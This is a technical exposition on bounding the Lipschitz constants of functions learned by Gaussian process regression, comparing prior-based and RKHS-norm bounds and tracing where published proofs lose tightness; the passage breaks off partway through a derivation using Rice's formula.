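# Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a learned function with high probability, and why the bounds are loose

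## Lipschitz constants, Gaussian processes and high-probability bounds

A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. It is useful for learning functions from data because people can test a function at only finitely many inputs. For example, an engineer might measure a robot arm's dynamics at a few hundred states, but the controller must also work at the states in between. If the dynamics change by at most L per unit of distance, each measurement also bounds them at nearby states. Enough measurements bound them on the whole compact domain, the closed and bounded set of inputs on which the arm will operate.

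The Lipschitz constant L depends on a function that is not yet known, so researchers prove or estimate bounds on L that hold with high probability. These bounds are often far larger than necessary. It is hard to say how much larger, because papers differ in what they treat as random, which function's constant they bound, and what they compare the bound with.

### The constant and the gradient

For a real-valued function f on a domain X, the condition is

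|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

The Lipschitz constant of f, written L(f), is the smallest number that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, since any larger number satisfies it too. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) uses the same convention and starts from a standard theorem. If f is differentiable and its domain is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), then L(f) equals the supremum, or least upper bound, of the gradient's norm over the domain. If distances between inputs are not Euclidean, the gradient must be measured in the corresponding dual norm.

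The proof bounds L(f) above and below by G, the largest gradient norm. The change in f along the straight line from x′ to x is the integral of the slope, which never exceeds G, so f changes by at most G times the distance. Hence L(f) ≤ G. Conversely, f changes at a rate close to G per unit of distance over a tiny step in the gradient's direction from a point where the gradient norm is close to G, so L(f) cannot be less than G.

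That argument relies on the domain being convex. The two tips of a horseshoe-shaped domain can lie close together, so f can rise gently along the horseshoe and still take very different values at two nearby points. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) allows safe sets that are not convex, so it bounds derivatives over the convex hull instead. The argument also relies on f having a continuous gradient on the whole compact domain, which guarantees that the gradient is bounded. The square root has no finite Lipschitz constant on [0, 1] because its slope grows without limit near zero.

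Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) test the theory in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* on the function f(x) = 1 − sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)) over a rectangle around the origin. The partial derivative in x₁ is −cos x₁, whose absolute value is at most 1. The partial derivative in x₂ is the slope of a logistic curve, which is at most 1/4. Both reach their largest absolute value at the origin, so the Lipschitz constant is L(f) = √(1 + 1/16), about 1.03.

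Given a Lipschitz constant L, a safe test result certifies a region around the tested point whose radius is the safety margin divided by L. If safety requires f ≥ 0, a test finds f(x₀) = 0.6, and L = 2, then f is safe everywhere within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of x₀. Using a looser bound of L = 20 for the same function shrinks the radius to 0.03. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes LoSBO, an algorithm that builds its safe set from such bounds around tested points while it searches for the best input of an unknown function.

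### Gaussian process regression

A bound that holds "with high probability" requires a probability distribution. Much of this literature uses a Gaussian process (GP), a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A GP is determined by its mean function, which most authors set to zero, and its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. Choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a prior, which describes which functions are likely before any data is observed.

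The standard choice for smooth functions is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

The signal standard deviation s sets how large the function's values typically are, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly they vary. Values one length scale apart have correlation 0.61, and values three length scales apart 0.01. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that the slopes depend on the ratio s/ℓ. Because the derivative of a smooth enough GP is itself a GP, the partial derivative at any single point under this prior is Gaussian with standard deviation s/ℓ. The Lipschitz constant, though, depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, and the hard part is bounding how much that exceeds the slope at a typical point.

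Regression means updating the prior with data. Suppose there are N measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σₙ. Collect the outputs in a vector y, the kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs in an N × N matrix K, and the kernel values between a new input x and the tested inputs in a vector c(x). Conditional on the data, f(x) is again Gaussian, with posterior mean and variance

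μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ c(x),

where I is the identity matrix. The mean μ is the model's prediction, a weighted sum of kernel bumps centred on the tested inputs. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) is the model's own measure of how far off that prediction may be. It starts from the prior value and falls near data. The measured outputs do not enter the formula for it, only the places where someone measured.

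For example, suppose s = ℓ = 1, σₙ = 0.1, and a single measurement at x = 0 gives y = 1. At that point the model predicts 0.99 with standard deviation 0.10. One length scale away, it predicts 0.60 with standard deviation 0.80. Three length scales away, the prediction is 0.01 and the standard deviation is back to 1.00, so the measurement has almost no effect there.

The basic theorems treat the kernel and its parameters as given, but in practice s and ℓ have to be estimated. The usual method, maximum marginal likelihood, picks the values under which the observed data are most probable. Lederer and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that this can leave the model overconfident where data are sparse.

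### What the probability refers to

The meaning of "L is at most 12 with probability at least 99 percent" depends on what is random. Three choices appear in the literature, and each gives a different guarantee. Throughout, δ is the failure probability, the allowed chance that the bound does not hold.

The 2019 theorem of Lederer and colleagues treats the function itself as random. It assumes that f is drawn from the prior and gives a number that exceeds L(f) for at least a fraction 1 − δ of draws. The probabilistic Lipschitz bound in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) is likewise a claim about the joint distribution of f and its partial derivatives. But an engineer with one robot has a single fixed f that was not drawn from the prior. With δ = 0.01, whether the 99 percent is meaningful for that robot depends on how well the prior describes the sort of function the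 engineer faces. If the true function is much rougher than ℓ suggests, the bound may be false for it, and repeating the measurements will not help.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, hold the function fixed and let only the measurement noise vary. They argue that robust control needs a set of candidate models that contains the true system in at least a fraction 1 − δ of possible data sets, whichever system in the assumed class is the true one. Sangeerth and colleagues use the same setting. Their system has n state components, each with its own GP and failure probability ε, and the combined confidence is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 98 percent for two components at ε = 0.01.

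A guarantee over the noise requires the extra assumption that the user knows a number B bounding the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. This norm measures the function's size and roughness relative to the kernel. Lederer and colleagues object that a suitable B can be hard to find even for someone who knows f. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization* concludes that safety based on such a bound cannot at present be ensured in practice. The objection seems right, but it is not enough reason to prefer a prior, since it is no easier to check whether a real function resembles a draw from an assumed prior.

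A function drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel lies in that kernel's RKHS with probability zero. A theorem for functions with RKHS norm at most B therefore covers almost none of the functions that the prior-based theorem covers, however large B is.

When the constant is estimated from observed slopes, the probability in the bound usually comes from the random choice of test points. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) estimates a constant from the steepest slopes in batches of randomly chosen input pairs, and its probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a weaker guarantee that holds for finite samples. After (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws, with probability 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of new draws will violate the estimated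 constant. For ε = δ = 0.01, this requires 461 draws.

A function can have a very large slope even when few pairs violate the estimated bound. Suppose a function is flat except for a narrow bump on 0.1 percent of the domain, and each draw is a pair of independent, uniformly chosen inputs. All 922 inputs miss the bump about 40 percent of the time. The estimated constant is then zero, although the true constant can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee still holds, because only about 0.2 percent of fresh pairs would touch the bump. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that the constant is a supremum over the whole domain, so samples that leave part of it untested support a lower confidence bound but not an upper one.

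These guarantees are not interchangeable, and their failure probabilities can be added only when they rest on compatible assumptions. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) takes its constant from the 2019 prior-based theorem and notes that every later statement must account for that theorem's failure probability. This is sound if the later statements also rest on the prior. For example, if L and the error bound each fail with probability 1 percent, the chance that at least one fails is at most 2 percent. The 2 percent figure is not meaningful if the same constant is paired with an error bound for functions of bounded RKHS norm under the same kernel, because functions drawn from the prior almost surely lie outside that RKHS when it is infinite-dimensional.

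### The function, the model and the error

An unqualified "L" in a paper may denote the Lipschitz constant of the unknown function f, the fitted model μ, or the error f − μ. Confusing these constants can invalidate a bound.

Unlike L(f), L(μ) can be bounded without assumptions about the world, because the user can inspect the model. For a neural network, the method of Latorre and colleagues computes an upper bound on L(μ) from the weights. Lederer and colleagues argue in the 2019 paper that the Lipschitz constant of a GP's posterior mean underestimates those of the functions the GP describes. They object to its use in place of L(f) in some work on Bayesian optimization. In the earlier example with a single measurement, the slope of the posterior mean peaks at 0.60, one length scale from the measurement, and then fades to zero. Where it has faded, functions drawn from the posterior still have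 slopes with a standard deviation close to 1. The mean is flatter because averaging over these functions cancels slopes that point in different directions.

The error at an untested input is at most the error at the nearest tested input plus L(f − μ), the Lipschitz constant of the error, times the distance between the two inputs. In a one-dimensional illustration by Knuth and colleagues, L(f − μ) is 0.19, no input is farther than 0.36 from a training point, and the largest training error is 0.12. The model is therefore within 0.12 + 0.19 × 0.36, or about 0.19, of the truth on the whole interval.

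The triangle inequality gives L(f − μ) ≤ L(f) + L(μ). Lederer and colleagues use that sum in their 2019 error bound, so they don't need to analyze the error separately, but the sum can be a very loose bound. For example, if f(x) = 10x + 0.1 sin x and the model is μ(x) = 10x, the sum is 20.1, while the error's actual Lipschitz constant is 0.1. Sangeerth and colleagues instead bound the derivatives of f − μ directly.

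### Two comparators for slack

The slack factor of a bound is the bound divided by what it ought to have been, and there are two defensible candidates for the denominator. One is the true constant L(f) of the function at hand. The other, for guarantees over the draw of the function, is the prior quantile q: the smallest number that is at least L(f) for a fraction 1 − δ of all functions under the prior. The two are related by

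bound / L(f) = (bound / q) × (q / L(f)).

The looseness can be calculated exactly for f(x) = ax on [0, 1], with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. This f is a GP, and L(f) = |a|. At δ = 0.01, the prior quantile of L(f) is 2.58. A common tail inequality, P(|a| > u) ≤ 2 exp(−u²/2), gives a bound of 3.26, which is 1.26 times the quantile. But half of all draws have |a| below 0.67, and at that median the bound is 4.8 times too large. For a draw with |a| = 0.1, it is about 33 times too large, even though the inequality still contributes only a factor of 1.26.

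The bound's excess over q comes from a loose proof, and better mathematics can remove it. The gap between q and L(f) arises because the bound must also cover functions other than the true one. No proof from the same prior at the same δ can remove that gap; doing so takes data, a different prior or a larger δ. A valid bound may fail by falling below L(f) on a fraction δ of draws, but a bound below q is not valid at the stated failure probability, so either the proof contains a mistake or the prior in the comparison is not the one the proof assumed.

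Papers do not always state what they compare a bound with. Lederer and colleagues describe their 2019 bound as conservative by a factor of 10 to 100 for a test function whose true Lipschitz constant is 1.03. They appear to compare the bound with that one function's constant, and they give no quantile of the Lipschitz constant under the prior, so we cannot tell from the factor alone how much a better proof could tighten the bound.

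## Bounds proved from a prior assumption about the function

In Theorem 3.2 of their 2019 paper, Lederer and colleagues turn a Gaussian process prior into a number for L(f) before anyone has measured f. With probability at least 1 − δ over draws from a zero-mean GP on a d-dimensional domain,

L(f) ≤ √(L₁² + … + L_d²), where

Lᵢ = vᵢ √(2 ln(2d/δ)) + 12√(6d) · max{vᵢ, √(r Λᵢ)}.

Here vᵢ is the largest standard deviation of the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ over the domain, Λᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of that derivative's kernel, and r is the extent of the domain. The term with the factor 12 bounds the expected maximum of the partial derivative, and the term with δ allows for draws whose maximum exceeds that expectation. The formula depends only on the kernel, the domain and δ.

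### The derivative is another Gaussian process

The average slope over a short step h along coordinate i is the difference between two values of f, divided by h. Differences of jointly Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian, and they remain so as h shrinks to zero. So ∂f/∂xᵢ is itself a GP with mean zero, and differentiating k once in each argument gives its kernel:

kᵢ(x, x′) = ∂²k(x, x′) / ∂xᵢ∂x′ᵢ.

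For the squared exponential kernel and two points t length scales apart along coordinate i, this is

kᵢ = (s²/ℓ²)(1 − t²) exp(−t²/2).

At t = 0 the variance is s²/ℓ², so vᵢ = s/ℓ. Slopes one length scale apart are uncorrelated, and slopes farther apart are negatively correlated, because a function that has risen well above its mean tends to fall back toward it.

The derivative kernel changes fastest at t ≈ 0.74, which gives Λᵢ ≈ 1.38 s²/ℓ³. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* gives this constant in closed form, as √(6(3 − √6)) · exp(√(3/2) − 3/2), but rounds it up to 3 in its working formula. The larger value helps because the paper uses a separate length scale ℓᵢ for each input, and kᵢ also varies along the other inputs. If some ℓⱼ is shorter than about 0.44 ℓᵢ, the derivative kernel changes faster along input j than along input i, and 1.38 s²/ℓᵢ³ is too small. The value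 3 is large enough until ℓⱼ drops below about 0.2 ℓᵢ.

### The expected maximum

The expected maximum of n Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation at most v is at most v√(2 ln n), however they are correlated. A domain contains infinitely many points, so this inequality gives no finite bound when applied to all of them at once. But slopes at neighbouring points are nearly equal, and a method called chaining uses that similarity.

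Write g for one of the partial derivatives, and measure the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of g(x) − g(x′). Choose a finite set of points that comes within some coarse distance of every point in the domain, then a larger set that comes within half that distance, and so on. The value g(x) is then the value at a coarse neighbour of x plus a series of corrections, one for each refinement. A correction at scale ε has a standard deviation of about ε, and the number of distinct corrections at that scale depends on N(ε), the number of points needed there. The largest correction is therefore of order ε√(ln N(ε)). Adding these up over all scales gives Dudley's entropy integral:

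E[max g] ≤ 12 ∫₀ᵛ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

The factor 12 allows for the rough counting. The 2019 proof mistakenly omits it where the integral first appears, then restores it a few lines later. Strictly, N(ε) is a packing number, the largest number of points that can all lie more than ε apart, but it never exceeds the covering number for balls of radius ε/2.

To count the points, Lederer and colleagues use only the Lipschitz constant Λ of the derivative kernel. The variance of g(x) − g(x′) is at most 2Λ‖x − x′‖, so a grid of cubes with edges proportional to ε²/Λ is fine enough, and

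N(ε) ≤ (1 + 4rΛ/ε²)ᵈ.

The exponent d comes out of the logarithm and then out of the square root as √d. What remains is the integral of √(ln(1 + 4rΛ/ε²)) from 0 to v. The paper cites an earlier result that this is at most √6 · max{v, √(rΛ)}, but a short proof is available. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a square root over an interval of length v is at most √v times the square root of the integral. The integral of the logarithm has a closed form and is at most v(2 + ln(1 + 4rΛ/v²)). Hence

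∫₀ᵛ √(ln(1 + 4rΛ/ε²)) dε ≤ v √(2 + ln(1 + 4rΛ/v²)).

If rΛ is no larger than v², the right-hand side is at most v√(2 + ln 5), or about 1.9v, which is less than √6 v. If rΛ is larger, the logarithm grows more slowly than 6rΛ/v², so the cited result still holds. However, that result replaces a logarithm of the domain's size with a square root, which makes the bound looser on a large domain.

The 2019 theorem defines r as the greatest distance between two points of the domain. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2023) restates the theorem with r as the edge length of a cube that contains the domain. For a cubic domain, this value is never larger than the 2019 one and is usually smaller. Both proofs omit a factor of √d when counting grid points, because they lay out the grid by the largest difference in any one coordinate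 but measure the kernel's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. Restoring the factor does no harm in practice, because the √6 leaves enough room to absorb it in up to 179 dimensions, even when r is the edge length.

### From the expected maximum to a probability

A draw can have a maximum above the expected one. The Borell–TIS inequality limits how often:

P(max g ≥ E[max g] + c) ≤ exp(−c²/(2v²)).

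Neither the size of the domain nor its dimension appears on the right, because the argument uses only the Lipschitz constant of the maximum. One can build g from independent standard Gaussian variables. Moving those variables by a distance h changes g at any point by at most vh, so it also changes the maximum by at most vh. A function of independent standard Gaussians with Lipschitz constant v fluctuates no more than a single Gaussian with standard deviation v, at least in its tails.

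The bound must cover negative slopes as well as positive ones, so there are 2d maxima to control, those of ∂f/∂xᵢ and −∂f/∂xᵢ for each coordinate. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Allowing each maximum to fail with probability δ/(2d) gives c = vᵢ√(2 ln(2d/δ)), the remaining term of the formula. If |∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ Lᵢ everywhere for every i, the gradient norm is at most the Euclidean norm of (L₁, …, L_d), which therefore bounds L(f) on a convex domain.

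For example, take the unit square (edge length r = 1) with s = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.01. The bound on the expected maximum is 48.8 for each coordinate. The Borell–TIS term adds 3.5, for a total of 52.3, and taking the norm over the two coordinates gives L(f) ≤ 74. By comparison, the slope at any single point, in any one direction, has a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound only to 77. Lederer and colleagues make the same point about the logarithm in their bound, which grows slowly as the failure probability shrinks. The relative increase is small here partly because the bound on the expected maximum is so large.

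*Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* applies the formula to a function of three inputs whose sign indicates whether a small model economy has a unique equilibrium. At 95 percent probability, the bounds on the three partial derivatives are 606.1, 872.2 and 140.03. Their norm would be 1,071, but the paper keeps the bounds separate and uses a coarser grid along the input with the smallest bound. This is a sensible way to save grid points whenever the next step of an argument can treat the coordinates separately.

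### What the theorem requires of the kernel and the domain

Theorem 3.2 requires the kernel to have continuous partial derivatives up to the fourth order. According to the 2023 paper, the squared exponential and Matérn 5/2 kernels both meet this condition. The index of a Matérn kernel, here 5/2, sets how smooth the functions drawn from the prior are.

Some condition of this kind is necessary, because draws from the Matérn 1/2 kernel are continuous but nowhere differentiable, and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. But the fourth-order condition looks stricter than the argument requires. The Matérn 3/2 kernel has no fourth derivative where its two arguments coincide, yet its draws have a continuous first derivative. Its derivative kernel is still Lipschitz, which is sufficient for the entropy integral.

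Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, list four-times-differentiable kernels among the strong smoothness assumptions of earlier work. They study an agent that learns the dynamics of its environment as a GP, and they bound the reward it loses while learning. Their kernel need only be bounded and Hölder continuous, which means that it changes by at most a constant times some power of the distance, with an exponent between 0 and 1. To prove the bound under these weaker conditions, they apply chaining directly to the model's errors, whereas earlier proofs used confidence sets or a grid. This avoids the Lipschitz constant and works for some priors under which no finite constant exists. But it does not give a value for L, which an engineer would need to extend test results from one state to the next.

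The same paper shows why the domain has to be bounded. Gaussian noise can push the agent's state anywhere, and the usual arguments about the maximum of a GP fail on an unbounded domain. Under a squared exponential prior, for instance, an unbounded domain contains infinitely many points whose slopes are nearly independent, so the largest slope is infinite. Flynn and colleagues first apply Borell–TIS repeatedly to prove that, with high probability, the visited states stay inside a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with the number of time steps.

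### Assuming the tail instead of deriving it

Theorists of Bayesian optimization usually put the same information into an assumption. Srinivas and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, suppose that there are constants a and b such that, for every coordinate j and every L > 0,

P(max |∂f/∂xⱼ| > L) ≤ a exp(−(L/b)²).

The assumption rests on a 2006 theorem by Ghosal and Roy about draws from sufficiently smooth kernels, which Lederer and colleagues also use to show that the partial derivatives are GPs with continuous draws. To get a Lipschitz constant, add up the failure chances of the d coordinates, set d·a·exp(−(L/b)²) equal to δ, and solve:

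L = b √(ln(da/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no partial derivative exceeds this L. The gradient norm is then at most √d·L, so L(f) ≤ b√(d ln(da/δ)).

The formula is shorter than Theorem 3.2 and looks less wasteful, but evaluating it requires a and b, and papers that make the assumption rarely give numerical values for either. Srinivas and colleagues needed only that a and b exist. They wanted to know how fast an optimizer's losses grow with the number of evaluations, and a and b appear inside logarithms in that result.

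A certificate requires values for a and b, and the prior restricts which values are valid. The slope at a single point already has a Gaussian tail with standard deviation s/ℓ, so b can never be less than √2 s/ℓ. Setting a = b = 1 therefore contradicts the prior whenever s = ℓ. One valid choice follows from Borell–TIS. If M is any upper bound on the expected maximum of a partial derivative with standard deviation v, then b = 2v and a = 2 exp(M²/(2v²)) satisfy the assumption. The tail assumption thus still requires a bound on the expected maximum, which enters through a. In one dimension, the smallest M that the entropy bound can return is 12√6 v, which makes a equal to 2e⁴³², a number with 188 digits. Only the logarithm of a matters, so the resulting constant at δ = 0.01 is still a tolerable 42v, compared with 33v from Theorem 3.2 directly.

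### One process over points and directions

Theorem 3.2 controls each coordinate separately and then combines the results as if every partial derivative could reach its largest value at the same point. Two recent proofs avoid this by treating the direction of the slope as another input. For a unit vector u, the slope of f at x in direction u is

Z(x, u) = u·∇f(x).

As a function of the pair (x, u), Z is again a zero-mean GP. Its domain is the set of all points combined with the unit sphere of directions, which is still compact. For a fixed x, the largest value of Z over all directions is the gradient norm, reached when u points along the gradient. The maximum over all pairs is therefore the largest gradient norm in the domain, which is L(f) when the domain is convex. One use of Borell–TIS then gives

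L(f) ≤ M + v* √(2 ln(2/δ)),

where M is now the expected maximum of |Z| and v* is the largest standard deviation of any directional derivative. No union over coordinates or signs is necessary. Even the 2 inside the logarithm is superfluous, because the sphere contains −u whenever it contains u.

*Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this device for an optimizer that follows estimated gradients in problems with up to 100 inputs. It also applies the device to two directions at once, using the process u·∇²f(x)w, where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives and u and w are unit vectors. The maximum of this process is the largest curvature, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The kernel must have four continuous derivatives, as in Theorem 3.2.

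For the squared exponential kernel, v* is s/ℓ in any dimension. With 100 inputs and δ = 0.01, the probability term is 3.3 s/ℓ, compared with 44.5 s/ℓ for the corresponding term in the coordinate-wise formula.

But these proofs don't establish how large M is. Jing and colleagues state that it is finite. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, Avella Medina and colleagues, 2025) uses the same process and derives the finiteness of M from Fernique's theorem, a general result on GPs with continuous draws. M cannot be small when the number of inputs d is large, because it is at least the expected gradient norm at a single point, which is close to √d · s/ℓ, or about 10 s/ℓ for 100 inputs. Applying the entropy integral over points and directions together could give an upper bound on M, but that would bring back the large constants of Theorem 3.2.

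Whether it matters that the constant has no known value depends on its use. Jing and colleagues say their analysis is concerned with orders of magnitude, for which a finite constant is enough. The missing value is more of a problem for Sopa and colleagues, whose algorithm tunes the settings of a machine learning method by testing them on individual users without revealing those users' data. The algorithm shortens any user's gradient estimate that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. The theory sets the maximum to M plus a Borell–TIS term with √(2 ln(2n/δ)), where n is the number of users. Since M has no stated value, the formula cannot produce a number, and in their experiment on a regression problem with grouped variables they set the maximum to 0.1.

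### A known RKHS norm

The alternative is to assume, without a prior, that f is a fixed function whose RKHS norm is at most a known number B. A Lipschitz bound then takes three lines to prove and involves no probability.

In an RKHS, evaluating a function at x is the same as taking its inner product with the kernel centred at x: f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. If the kernel is smooth enough, differentiating both sides in direction u gives

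u·∇f(x) = ⟨f, u·∇ₓk(x, ·)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of u·∇ₓk(x, ·). The square of that norm is the sum of uᵢuⱼ ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ over all i and j, evaluated at x′ = x. This is exactly the variance that the directional derivative u·∇f(x) would have if f were a draw from the GP. Therefore

L(f) ≤ B v*,

which for the squared exponential kernel is B·s/ℓ. The size of the domain and the number of inputs do not appear.

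For example, let s = ℓ = 1 and let f be a single kernel bump, f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2). Its RKHS norm is 1, so the bound is 1, but its steepest slope is 0.61. Still, no better bound is possible from B alone, because the function u·∇ₓk(x, ·), rescaled to have norm B, has a slope of exactly Bv* at x. Under this assumption, the bound can therefore be loose only because B overstates the function's norm or because the function has a large norm without being steep.

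Sopa and colleagues use a related inequality for noise-free measurements. It bounds the error of the estimated gradient by the RKHS norm times the square root of the gradient's total posterior variance. With no data, the estimate is zero and the inequality becomes ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ B√d · s/ℓ for the squared exponential kernel. This bound is √d times larger than necessary because it adds the variances of all d directions when the largest alone would be enough.

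### Why draws from the prior have infinite norm

It is tempting to combine the two assumptions by drawing f from the GP and looking up its norm. That fails for any kernel whose RKHS is infinite-dimensional. On a compact domain, a continuous kernel has an expansion in orthogonal functions φ₁, φ₂, … with positive weights λ₁, λ₂, …, and a draw from the GP has the form

f = z₁√λ₁ φ₁ + z₂√λ₂ φ₂ + …,

where the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The squared RKHS norm of a function with coefficients cᵢ is the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ. For the draw, the weights cancel and the sum is z₁² + z₂² + …. Each term is 1 on average, so the first n terms add up to about n, and the total is infinite with probability one.

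The weights λᵢ shrink fast enough for a draw to be a well-behaved function. The norm divides by the same weights, which cancels the prior's suppression of fine detail in the draw. A posterior mean, by contrast, is a finite sum of kernel functions, so its norm is always finite.

The conflict disappears if the expansion has only finitely many terms. In the earlier example of a random line, f(x) = ax, the kernel is xx′ and the RKHS norm is |a|, which is also the Lipschitz constant. Setting B to the 99 percent quantile of the norm therefore gives the exact prior quantile of L(f).

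### The case for each assumption

Lederer and colleagues argue for the prior in 2019 mainly because it covers more functions. The smoother the kernel, the smaller its RKHS, and the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Functions in that RKHS also extend to the whole of space and fade to zero at infinity. Since an analytic function can be extended in only one way, the RKHS contains no straight lines and no constants other than zero. Their test function contains a sine wave and does not fade to zero either, so no finite B exists for it under any squared exponential kernel.

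They also claim that the draws of a squared exponential GP correspond to all continuous functions, but this is true only in the sense that every continuous function on the domain has draws arbitrarily close to it. The draws are infinitely differentiable, whereas the square root on [0, 1] has draws arbitrarily close to it and no finite Lipschitz constant. A function's closeness in value to a draw therefore implies nothing about its slopes. Whether a Lipschitz bound derived from this prior holds for f depends on whether f has the slopes of a typical draw.

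The 2023 paper comes closer to this when it separates the assumption's two effects, which are to limit which functions are possible and to weight those functions by probability. The paper treats the limit as easy to satisfy by choosing a suitable kernel. The weighting can mislead when f is improbable under the prior, because the theory can then produce a set of functions that has high prior probability but does not contain f. The paper proposes tuning the kernel or recalibrating the model after training, and concludes that the assumption is not restrictive in practice. Tuning does help, but it makes the kernel depend on the data, and the δ in Theorem 3.2 does not account for errors in the tuned parameters.

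*Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* defends the prior on grounds of consistency. It argues that treating f as a draw from the prior is the natural assumption in a Bayesian analysis, because this gives the distribution of f at untested inputs, which every rule for choosing the next test already depends on. Someone who accepts the prior for the search therefore makes no new assumption by using it to bound L. However, a wrong prior may make a certificate based on it false, whereas in the search it may waste some evaluations.

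The RKHS assumption appeals to those who want a guarantee for one particular system, as Fiedler and colleagues do in their robust control argument. The Lipschitz bound holds for every function in the class whose norm is at most B, so the function doesn't have to be typical. In their comparison of earlier results, Flynn and colleagues note that Bayesian theorems of this type allow any prior confined to a ball in the RKHS. This excludes GP priors, which they count as a limitation.

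The RKHS assumption has another weakness as a way to bound L. B implies a Lipschitz constant but can't be derived from one, because B restricts derivatives of every order. Engineers often have some idea of the steepest slope, and Lederer and colleagues note that simplified physical models frequently supply one in control problems, but hardly anyone has a comparable feel for an RKHS norm. A user who trusts a physical bound on the slope can use it directly in the later calculations, without B or Theorem 3.2. The prior-based theorem is meant for users who have no such bound. Their main difficulty is getting s and ℓ right, because the formula is only as good as the ratio s/ℓ.

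## Where the proof loses tightness

For a function of one input on an interval ten length scales long, Theorem 3.2 gives a Lipschitz bound of about 112. With the same prior and the same failure probability of 0.01, a different argument gives about 3.6. Nearly all the difference comes from the step that bounds the expected maximum.

With one input, L(f) is the largest absolute slope of f, which makes it easy to see how much each step of the proof loosens the bound. We use the squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1, an interval of length r = 10 and δ = 0.01. The results extend to other kernel parameters if the interval is measured in length scales and the bounds are multiplied by s/ℓ. Except where we name a source, we calculated the numbers below from the published formulas.

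### From 112 to 27 within the same proof

The slope f′ has standard deviation v = 1, and its kernel has Lipschitz constant Λ = 1.38. Theorem 3.2 therefore gives

√(2 ln 200) + 12√6 · √13.8 = 3.3 + 109.2 = 112.5.

The 3.3 is the Borell–TIS term. The other 97 percent of the bound is the limit on the expected maximum.

That limit starts as 12 times an entropy integral, which Lederer and colleagues then replace with a simpler expression. In this case the integral is

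∫₀¹ √(ln(1 + 55.2/ε²)) dε = 2.42,

while the expression that replaces it, √6 · √13.8, is 9.10. Evaluating the integral numerically takes a computer a fraction of a second and lowers the whole bound from 112.5 to 32.4.

The integrand is also larger than necessary because the proof limits the difference between nearby slopes only through Λ. For points a distance t apart, this bounds the standard deviation of the difference by √(2Λt) = √(2.76t). The exact variance is 2(1 − (1 − t²) exp(−t²/2)), which is close to 3t² for small t and never exceeds it, so the standard deviation is at most √3·t. At t = 0.01, the first bound is 0.166 and the second is 0.017.

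With the linear bound, the number of grid points needed at scale ε = 0.1 falls from about 5,500 to about 170. But only the square root of the logarithm of that number enters the integral, so the integral falls only from 2.42 to 1.96, and the bound on L(f) from 32.4 to 26.7.

The factor 12 is harder to avoid within this method, because it comes from a proof that must hold for every Gaussian process. One standard derivation builds it from three smaller factors. Each step of the chain moves to a grid twice as fine, and neighbours on successive grids may be three times the finer scale apart, which gives a factor of 3. Each correction belongs to a pair of grid points, so the number of corrections can be as large as the square of the number of points. Together with the √2 in the Gaussian maximum inequality, this gives a factor of 2. Replacing the sum over scales with an integral can contribute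 another factor of 2. For a smooth process on an interval, all three factors are larger than necessary.

### Rice's formula

An older method counts how often the slope crosses a high level. If f′ exceeds u somewhere on the interval, then either it starts above u or it crosses u from below at least once. The probability of at least one crossing is no more than the expected number of crossings, so

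P(max f′ > u) ≤ P(f′(0) > u) + E[number of upcrossings of u].

Over a short step h, the slope f′ crosses u upward if f″ is positive and f′ starts below u by less than h·f″. Since f′ has the same variance everywhere, f′ and f″ at a single point are uncorrelated and, being jointly Gaussian, independent. For a given positive f″, the probability of an upcrossing is therefore about h·f″ times the density of f′ at u. Averaging over f″ and dividing by h gives the expected number of upcrossings per unit length, which is the density of f′ at u times the mean of the positive part of f″.

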